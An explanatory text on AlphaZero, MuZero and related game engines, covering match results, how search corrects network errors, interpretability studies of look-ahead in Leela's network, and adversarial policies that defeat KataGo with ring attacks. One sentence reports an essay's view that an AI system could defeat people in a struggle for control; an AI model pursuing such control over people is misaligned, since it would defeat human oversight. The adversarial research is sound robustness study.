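DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps in each game, with 4,096 positions per step. It used 5,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, to play the training games, and 64 newer TPUs to train the network. AlphaZero then played a 100-game match in each game at one minute per move, running on a single machine with four TPUs. In shogi it played Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and in Go it played the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

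| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

These scores correspond to Elo leads of about 100 points in chess, 400 in shogi and 70 in Go. In chess, 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins came with the white pieces.

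AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second in chess, while Stockfish searched 70 million. In shogi, AlphaZero searched 40,000 a second and its opponent 35 million. AlphaZero won in both games while searching one position for every 875 its opponent searched.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on 5,000 chips, which is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip. Newspapers widely repeated the four-hour figure, which reflects how much hardware Google used as much as the speed of the method.

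### The complaints and the longer match

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* reprints a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who considered the result not particularly meaningful. Stockfish normally spends extra time on positions that need it, which it could not do with a fixed minute per move. The version used was a year old and ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of computation), far more than its developers had properly tested. Its table of stored positions was also much too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

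A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that Stockfish would overwrite most of what it had stored in its small, one-gigabyte table within a second or two. Each entry takes about 10 bytes, so at 70 million positions a second Stockfish would write 700 megabytes a second. In a one-minute search, it would therefore lose the benefit of storing entries.

Others complained about the hardware. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) compared the contest to one between a supercar and a Ford Focus, and Nakamura told Doggers that Stockfish had been running on the equivalent of his laptop. Nakamura exaggerated, since few laptops can run 64 threads, but the two machines were very different.

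DeepMind answered a year later with a longer match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *Science*, describes it. Stockfish's settings followed those of the computer championship it had won in 2016, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
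| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Table of stored positions | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| AlphaZero's result | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |

The main opponent was still Stockfish 8, but AlphaZero also won matches against a development version from January 2018 and a version with a strong opening book. In shogi, it won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo. In Go, it trained for 13 days instead of the earlier 34 hours and won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

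The two chess programs could not compete on the same hardware, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero's network would run very slowly without them. DeepMind instead reduced AlphaZero's thinking time. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while searching about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) also compares the speed of one of the program's TPUs to that of a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. Playing at AlphaZero's level therefore did not require a supercomputer, although training it took thousands of chips.

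The longer match established that AlphaZero was stronger, but the share of draws also rose from 72 to 84 per cent, which supported Romstad's prediction. In the ChessBase article *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, Albert Silver (2018) calls the result roughly the same as before and puts AlphaZero's lead at 104 Elo points. However, its score of 57.45 per cent over 1,000 games corresponds to a lead of only about 52 points, so better conditions for Stockfish seem to have halved the margin.

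DeepMind ran all these matches itself, and outsiders could not test the program. Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built on the same design, provides better, independent evidence for the method. The match against Stockfish 8 also does not show that MCTS is a better search than alpha-beta, because the two programs evaluated positions differently as well.

The match did show that a program could learn chess evaluation without human advice. During self-play, AlphaZero discovered the twelve most popular human openings on its own. In several games it gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later, which an evaluation based on counting material tends to discourage. Albert Silver quotes Kasparov as saying that ordinary programs reflect their programmers' prejudices and that AlphaZero preferred active pieces to extra ones.

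### Where AlphaZero still uses the written rules

AlphaZero has no opening book, endgame tables or quiescence search, but programmers gave it the rules of each game. It needs them to run and score its self-play games, and to tell the network things the board does not show, such as whether a player may still castle. Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three uses of the rules within the search. The chess ending in which White's rook can take the pawn on a7 illustrates all three.

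When a simulation selects the capture, a hand-written program applies the rules of the game to produce the new position, as in Stockfish. The network only evaluates that position.

The program also uses the rules to determine which moves are legal. AlphaZero's chess network produces a number for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, one for every combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving. Black has only about 20 legal moves after the capture. The program sets the priors of all the others to zero, so the search never follows an illegal move, even if the network gives one a high prior. It then scales up the remaining priors so that they add up to 1. If the network gave 0.6 and 0.2 to two legal moves and 0.2 to an illegal one, the legal moves would end up with 0.75 and 0.25.

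Finally, the rules determine when the game is over. If a simulation reaches Black's rook move to c1, the written program detects checkmate. The search stops there and backs up a definite loss for White, whatever value the network would have given the position. Below the root, MuZero's search uses a trained network instead of the written rules in all three places.

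## How much the search adds, and which mistakes it leaves

AlphaZero's network can play without the search by choosing the move with the highest prior probability. The simplest measure of what the search adds is the difference in strength between the network alone and the full program.

### The network on its own

In Go, search made a very large difference. Silver and colleagues trained a bigger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and entered it in a tournament with earlier programs, at five seconds a move. The full program reached 5,185 Elo, and its network without search reached 3,055. The network alone was therefore nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3,144), but much weaker than the one that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. A gap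 that large can't be measured directly, so the figure depends on results against the programs in between. Even so, search clearly took the program from roughly professional level to far beyond any person.

In chess, even a very short search makes a large difference. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search.

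| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In the "value alone" column, the program scores the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This is already a one-ply search, and it needs the rules to produce the new positions. At AlphaZero's speed in its 2017 match, 400 simulations would take about five milliseconds.

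Longer searches add strength, with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates an AlphaZero-style program at 1,658 Elo without search, 3,114 with 10,000 simulations a move, and 3,251 with 100,000. A much smaller network, trained to copy the program's main network, reached 2,873 with 100,000 simulations. This was below the main network's rating with 10,000, so extra search did not make up for the weaker network.

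The best engines rely on search and networks to different degrees. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from one engine list in April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish, which relies more on search, and 3444 for Leela, which relies more on its network. The contributions of search and network are also hard to separate exactly, because the bare network learned by imitating the results of earlier searches and so got some of its strength from search.

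### Chess without a search

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of a search engine's skill they could transfer to a network that does not search when it plays. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce them.

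They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million weights. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value.

The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which it had to play correctly to the end. It can't have memorised most of them, because only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data. In blitz games on Lichess it was rated 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated 2299, more than 400 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it.

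They offer several possible reasons why the network rates higher against people than against programs. People tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups seldom meet and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks "master" strength. That seems the safer label, because online blitz ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

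Two of the network's weaknesses come directly from its lack of search and memory. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's only input is the current position, so it can't detect repetition. And when several moves all have a predicted value close to 100 per cent, the network may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move, which can lead to a draw. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning. The program rated 2895 therefore used some search, but only in positions that were already winning.

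Later networks are stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 191 million weights trained on games that Leela played against itself with search. On the scale that puts Ruoss's network at 2299, this one reached 2374 when run once per move and 2466 when it scored the position after each legal move. The same design made the full Leela engine more than 100 Elo points stronger, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

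### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays this well without a search might have learned a huge number of rules of thumb, or how to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of look-ahead in Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists at every layer, so the researchers could test which squares mattered to its choice of move, and at which layer.

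"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning move, that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where it can be captured. Black's only legal reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have some record of the rook move before it recommends the knight move.

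To test this, the researchers used a technique called activation patching. They made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example with one piece removed, in which the winning move worked less well. They ran the network on both versions. During the run on the original position, they replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered version, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

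In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so a reduction of 1.88 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would lower the probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

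The researchers also found a part of the network that often carried information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. Cutting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a small program to predict the destination square of White's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was correct 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it worked from a network with random weights.

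The three results support each other, and the first two show that the information affects the network's choice of move, which a successful prediction alone could not show. The results do not show that the network looks ahead in every position, because the puzzles were unusually tactical and the researchers kept only those that the network had solved. The researchers followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines, as a real search does. They also could not say exactly how the look-ahead works.

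Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied some of these questions in the same network and found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, although the signal at the seventh was weak. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that belonged to one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers both. The effects varied greatly with the type of position, and in some types no single part of the network seemed to matter much.

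A chess program without an explicit search may still plan ahead. In an ordinary engine, a programmer can print the search tree to see which lines the program examined and how it scored them. The code of a searchless program contains no such tree, and Jenner and colleagues needed thousands of selected puzzles to find evidence that Leela's network looks ahead along a single line. They suggest that networks like Leela's could be useful for studying the risks of learned optimisation, in which training produces a search procedure that nobody wrote.

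### Mistakes that search corrects

The network's internal look-ahead does not always decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner's tests on them. The look-ahead still affected the output, but the late layers favoured safer moves. Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

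To check this explanation, the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Caution is often right in ordinary games, and better results on puzzles don't necessarily mean better play. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of a Leela network on puzzles alone. It made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength.

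Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which a newer Leela network preferred another move to an immediate checkmate. White could give mate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues found that the network gave too much weight to defending White's own position.

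A search easily corrects mistakes like these. With a prior of 28.8 per cent, the mating move would be among the first the search tried, and the program would then detect checkmate by applying the written rules. Search also handles the forgotten puzzles easily. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move on average. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it had chosen, so the program only had to look at the resulting positions to correct the prior.

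Search is much less help when the evaluation is wrong in the same way throughout the part of the tree that it reaches.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go engine that learned by self-play with a method like AlphaZero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary also used a network and MCTS, but it trained only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

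The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first had it play early versions of KataGo without search. Each time it won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary used a simple trick to make KataGo pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

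A second adversary, trained against this protected version, exposed a deeper fault. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could often save the ring, but its network misjudges the position. For most of such a game, the network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

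With 600 simulations a move, this adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo, which used 4,096. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations. The adversary's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. It won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used a million simulations a move, and 72 per cent of another 50 when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware.

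The selection rule and the averaging help explain why. KataGo's network guides the search and scores the leaves, so if it scores the ring as safe, the search runs few simulations of lines that would save it. Averaging can't correct the evaluation either, because most of the leaf scores probably contain the same error.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it, but humans can use its method too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the method against several other leading Go programs.

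### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move, and it did so with a slightly different ring.

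Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The table lists the results of newly trained adversaries that used some form of the ring attack.

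| Version of KataGo | Simulations a move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Each repaired version had learned to handle the rings it had seen, but not rings of a new size or shape, differences that people find trivial. The KataGo version from the nine-round experiment beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train that version, won 81 per cent of games against it when it used 512 simulations a move.

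Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In this one, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but did worse against longer searches.

Their other defence was a new kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program with a transformer instead, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play causes the problem, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits their shared weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types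 of network and tests the combination against Wang's original adversary. That is a weaker test than training a new adversary against it, since KataGo's retrained networks also did well against the original adversary.

The repairs have helped, in that attacks on the retrained networks need more computing power for each percentage point of wins. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make attacks on KataGo require too much computing power to be practical. The later results show that this had not happened by May 2024.

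### A blocked chess position

Stockfish can also misjudge a fortress, a defence that the stronger side cannot break through. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a position in which White has several extra pieces, including rooks, but Black can draw by ignoring them and moving the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White.

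The search doesn't correct this because White still has the extra pieces at every leaf, and extra pieces usually win. The game is drawn only after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the search can't find the draw until that 100-ply limit comes within its reach. This resembles the horizon effect, except that the search misses White's permanent lack of progress rather than a coming event.

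According to the essay, Leela does no better on these positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows an exception, a fortress that a Leela network correctly evaluates as drawn and in which it finds the only move that draws.

One reply to the essay argues that the problem is probably not hard to fix. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes tests in which versions of the engine play each other, and fortresses are so rare that recognising them has not been worth the extra code. The essayist accepts that a fix is possible but thinks the deeper fault is that Stockfish judges a position piece by piece, whereas people see it as a whole.

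### What "superhuman" promises

Engines are called "superhuman" because of their results against opponents who play normally. Those results are weak evidence of how an engine will play in any single position, or against an opponent who has looked for a particular weakness. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so a single scale of strength cannot describe all three results.

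A blind spot doesn't necessarily help the engine's opponents, however. Stockfish's trouble with fortresses hardly helps people beat it, because they rarely survive long enough to build one. The essay on Stockfish concludes more broadly that an AI system could defeat people in a struggle for control while still failing at tasks they find easy. KataGo's weakness was more useful to its opponents because they could bring it about in game after game. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before, even though KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it. Finding the weakness took a copy of the network to practise against and about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

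## MuZero: search over a learned model

AlphaZero can search only if a programmer has written rules that specify what each move does, and for many problems nobody can write them. For example, no available function gives the exact result of every movement a robot makes in its surroundings. MuZero keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the written rules with a trained network.

Most earlier programs with learned models tried to predict what they would see next, sometimes down to the individual pixels of a video game. This takes a lot of computation, and much of the predicted detail doesn't affect which action is best. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) note in *MuZero* that in Atari games these programs did worse than good programs with no model. MuZero's network predicts only what the search uses: the policy prior, the value and the reward. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain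 this choice by saying that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops. A reward is a number that the program receives after an action, such as the points it scores in a video game. In chess the only reward is 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game.

### The three functions

MuZero's network has three parts, which its designers write as functions:

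- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the observations so far into a hidden state, the list of numbers that stands for the current position.
- r, s′ = g(s, a) takes a hidden state and an action and gives a reward and the next hidden state.
- p, v = f(s) takes a hidden state and gives a prior for each action and a value.

The letter f stood for the written rules earlier. In MuZero, g does that job, and f corresponds to AlphaZero's network.

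In chess, h receives the last 100 positions, which is enough to predict a draw under the 50-move rule. The hidden state is a grid the size of the board, with 256 numbers for each square, or 16,384 in total. In Atari games, h receives the last 32 screens. It also receives the last 32 actions, because an action may not visibly change the screen.

In the chess ending described earlier, White's rook on a1 can take the pawn on a7. To try this move, the program gives g the current hidden state and a description of the move. The description consists mainly of two grids, one with a 1 on the starting square and the other with a 1 on the target square. It doesn't identify either piece, so that information has to come from the hidden state.

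### One simulation

Suppose MuZero is playing White in this ending. It runs h once on the real position, and f gives the priors and the value. The program removes the illegal moves, leaving 19 legal moves. It then runs simulations with the same selection rule as AlphaZero.

If the first simulation selects the capture on a7, g computes a new hidden state, and f gives its value and the priors for Black's replies. The program stores these results in the tree and backs up the value. If the next simulation selects the same capture, followed by Black's rook move to c1, the program looks up the stored hidden state and runs g and f again. AlphaZero would detect the checkmate using the rules it was given, but MuZero backs up the value from f, which should be close to the value of a certain loss if the network is well trained.

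Each simulation runs g and f at most once, so it takes about as much computation as one of AlphaZero's. After a real move, MuZero runs h on the new position and starts a new search.

Video games need two changes to this search, because points can come at any time and scores have no fixed upper limit. First, the program adds the rewards that g predicts along the path to the value of the leaf. It discounts later rewards by a factor slightly below 1 for each step. Second, it rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. If those are 2 and 12, an average of 5 becomes 0.3. Without this step, the large scores in some games would outweigh the prior in the selection rule.

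### Training the model

Like AlphaZero, MuZero generates and stores its own training games, using search to choose its moves. The training procedure picks a position from a stored game and runs h on the observations up to that point. It then applies g five times, once for each of the next five actions played, which gives six hidden states including the first. At each state, it compares the network's predictions with the record of the game.

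The loss adds up the errors:

l = Σₖ₌₀…₅ [ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ)] + Σₖ₌₁…₅ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖².

Here t is the starting position and k counts the steps after it. As in AlphaZero's loss, the policy target π is the share of search visits each move received, and z is the value target. MuZero, however, sums the errors over six positions instead of one. The new term, ℓʳ, compares the predicted reward, r, with the reward the program received, u. MuZero omits this term for board games.

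Suppose the stored game is the chess ending, and White took the pawn and was mated. Starting from the position before the capture, the value target is a win for Black at every step. After one step, the policy target is the result of Black's search, which probably gave most of its visits to the mating move. If the network gets the prior for that move wrong, training propagates the error back through g and h and adjusts all three functions together. This is how g learns what a capture does without being given the resulting position.

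In board games, the value target is simply the final result. Atari games can last up to 30 minutes, so the target there combines the next few rewards with a later estimate:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ,

where γ is the discount and ν is the value that the search found n steps later. If the next three rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the discount is 0.9 and the later value is 2, the target is

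0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 2 = 2.358.

In its Atari runs, MuZero looked ten steps ahead and used a discount of 0.997, so a point scored 100 steps later counted as about 0.74 of a point.

#### What the hidden state has to contain

No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the board. The network may encode a position in any way, leave out a piece that no longer matters, or give two different positions the same hidden state. None of this increases the loss as long as the predicted priors, values and rewards are right.

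A model is value equivalent if it predicts rewards and values correctly, whether or not it represents the world correctly. The rewards along a line of play in the model add up to the same total as in the real game when both start from the same real position. Schrittwieser and colleagues took the idea from the predictron, a 2017 program that predicted values but did not choose actions. MuZero's training pushes the model towards value equivalence but does not guarantee it.

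### What replaces the written rules

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how MuZero replaces each of the three uses that AlphaZero's search makes of the rules.

| Task in the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Find the result of a move | Written rules give the new position | g gives a new hidden state |
| Exclude illegal moves | Written rules set their priors to zero everywhere in the tree | Written rules do this at the root only |
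| Recognise the end of the game | Written rules stop the search and give the true result | The search carries on, and f gives the value |

Below the root, the search can try illegal moves but rarely does. Illegal moves get no visits at the root, so every policy target assigns them zero probability. Training unrolls the model along stored games and uses these targets for the later positions too, so the network quickly learns to give illegal moves very low priors.

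A simulation can also continue past the end of a game. After the checkmate on c1, it might select a "reply" for White, and g would produce another hidden state. To keep such lines harmless, training treats a finished game as staying in its final position, so the network learns to predict the same value however many moves follow.

MuZero works without the rules only in its search below the root, although DeepMind advertised it as mastering these games "without rules". Programmers still supply the list of conceivable moves and write the program that runs the real game. This program provides the position and the legal moves after each real move, determines when the game is over, and gives the reward. MuZero learns to predict what the program will do, but it can't play an illegal move on the real board or change how the program scores the game.

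### The first results

MuZero's results date from 2019, and the final paper appeared in *Nature* in December 2020. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to train the network. When both programs ran 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go.

The Go result is surprising because AlphaZero's search had a perfect model and its network had 20 residual blocks, compared with 16 in MuZero's. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may store analysis in its hidden states, so that each run of g can build on the analysis from the previous state. AlphaZero's network analyses every position from scratch.

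Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points in Go when they raised its thinking time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. They compare this gain to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional.

#### Atari

Researchers had long used a set of 57 Atari games to test programs that learn from the screen, and the best results had come from programs without a model. To compare games with different scoring, researchers convert each score to a percentage, with random play at 0 and a human tester at 100. In Breakout, random play scored 1.72, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864, so MuZero's result is (864 − 1.72)/(30.47 − 1.72), or about 3,000 per cent.

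The table compares MuZero with the strongest earlier programs, both those that used a large amount of play and those that used a small amount. MuZero Reanalyze is a version designed to need less data.

| Program | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

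MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

MuZero failed completely in some games, which the averages don't show. In the per-game results from Schrittwieser and colleagues, it scored higher than the human tester in 51 games and lower in six. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, while the tester scored 4,753. That game requires a long series of correct moves before a player scores anything, so a program that explores partly at random may never reach the first points and have no reward to learn from. In Skiing, MuZero did worse than random play.

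Search also contributed less to Atari play than to Go. The trained program improved only slightly with more simulations, up to about 100, and it played well even when it followed the network's first choice. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with a program that learned a model during training but played directly from its policy, without deep search. MuZero's Atari scores are therefore weak evidence that searching over a learned model is necessary to play such games well.

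### Reusing old games

MuZero's policy targets for a stored game come from the search it ran at the time, when its network was weaker, so it misses most of what it could learn from that game. MuZero Reanalyze searches the old positions again with the latest network. The recorded moves and rewards stay the same, but the new search usually produces better policy targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues used these new targets in 80 per cent of training updates. They also used each position about twenty times as often and shortened the value target from ten steps to five, so that it depended less on the old moves.

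With this method, the program learned from 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. The ordinary version used more than ten years of play per game. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) later applied the same method to fixed collections of recorded games, so that a program could learn without playing new ones.

### Games of chance

MuZero's dynamics function g predicts exactly one next hidden state for each action. This suits chess, but when the result of an action depends on chance, as in backgammon, one hidden state has to represent all the possible results, which can mislead the search.

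Suppose a player rolls a die and then either passes or bets. A bet wins 6 points if the die shows a six and loses 6 otherwise, so a sensible player bets only after a six, and every bet in the recorded games won 6 points. A model that uses the same hidden state after every roll learns that betting there is worth 6, and a search that relies on this model may value the roll at almost 6. The roll's true value is 1, because the player wins 6 points only one time in six and otherwise passes.

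*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this kind of error and reports that MuZero nevertheless performed surprisingly well in games with chance. One reason is that the search visits actions with a low policy prior less often. Players in the example bet after only one roll in six, so the bet has a low prior.

Stochastic MuZero removes the problem by splitting each step in two. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes a function that first computes an "afterstate", the situation after the player's action but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls. Another function gives the probability of each chance outcome, and g then combines the afterstate with one outcome to give the next hidden state. With h and f, the model has five functions.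 The search uses the usual selection rule for players' choices and samples chance outcomes from the predicted probabilities.

Stochastic MuZero learns the possible chance outcomes without being told them. During training, an extra network assigns one of a fixed set of codes to what happened next in the recorded game, and the program learns to predict that code in advance. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already used such codes in a tree search. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero learned to use 21 codes, the number of different rolls of two dice. In Go, which involves no chance, it used only one and played as well as the original MuZero.

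Stochastic MuZero also beat GNU Backgammon, a strong program, at its Grandmaster setting, while searching far fewer positions than the several million GNU Backgammon examines per move. The puzzle 2048 adds a numbered tile at random after each move. Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero did better at it than earlier programs that searched using the game's real rules. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts Stochastic MuZero's average score at about 510,000 and calls this comparable to the scores of other learning programs, so the advantage may be small.

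### Too many actions to list

When MuZero adds a position to its tree, it lists every possible action. Go has 362 actions, including the pass, but a robot's joint can move to any angle. Even if each of 21 joints had three settings, there would be about ten billion combinations.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) solves this with Sampled MuZero, which draws a small number of actions at random from the network's policy and searches only those. The search also needs a corrected prior, because an action with a high prior is already more likely to be in the sample, and using the original prior as well would count that preference twice. In the simplest version, the corrected prior is the action's share of the draws. If the program draws 20 times and gets the same action five times, that action's prior in the search is 0.25.

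In Go, a version of Sampled MuZero that considered 50 sampled moves at each position came close to the strength of one that considered all 362. In Ms. Pac-Man, sampling three of Atari's 18 actions was enough, but two were too few. Sampled MuZero learned to control a simulated human body with 56 controls, and it did better than earlier programs after less than a tenth of their practice. A sample can miss the best action, so the program adds some noise at the root to give unlikely actions a chance of being sampled.

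### Too few simulations

AlphaZero and MuZero learn by imitating their own searches, which works only if the search chooses better than the network. With very few simulations, it may choose worse. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, give an example with three actions:

| Action | Prior | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
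| C | 0.2 | 1 |

If the network picks actions at random according to its priors, it gets 0.2 on average. If a search uses its two simulations on the two most likely actions, it tries A and B, finds that both are worth 0 and plays one of them, which is worse than picking from the priors. Training on that choice would lower the prior for C further.

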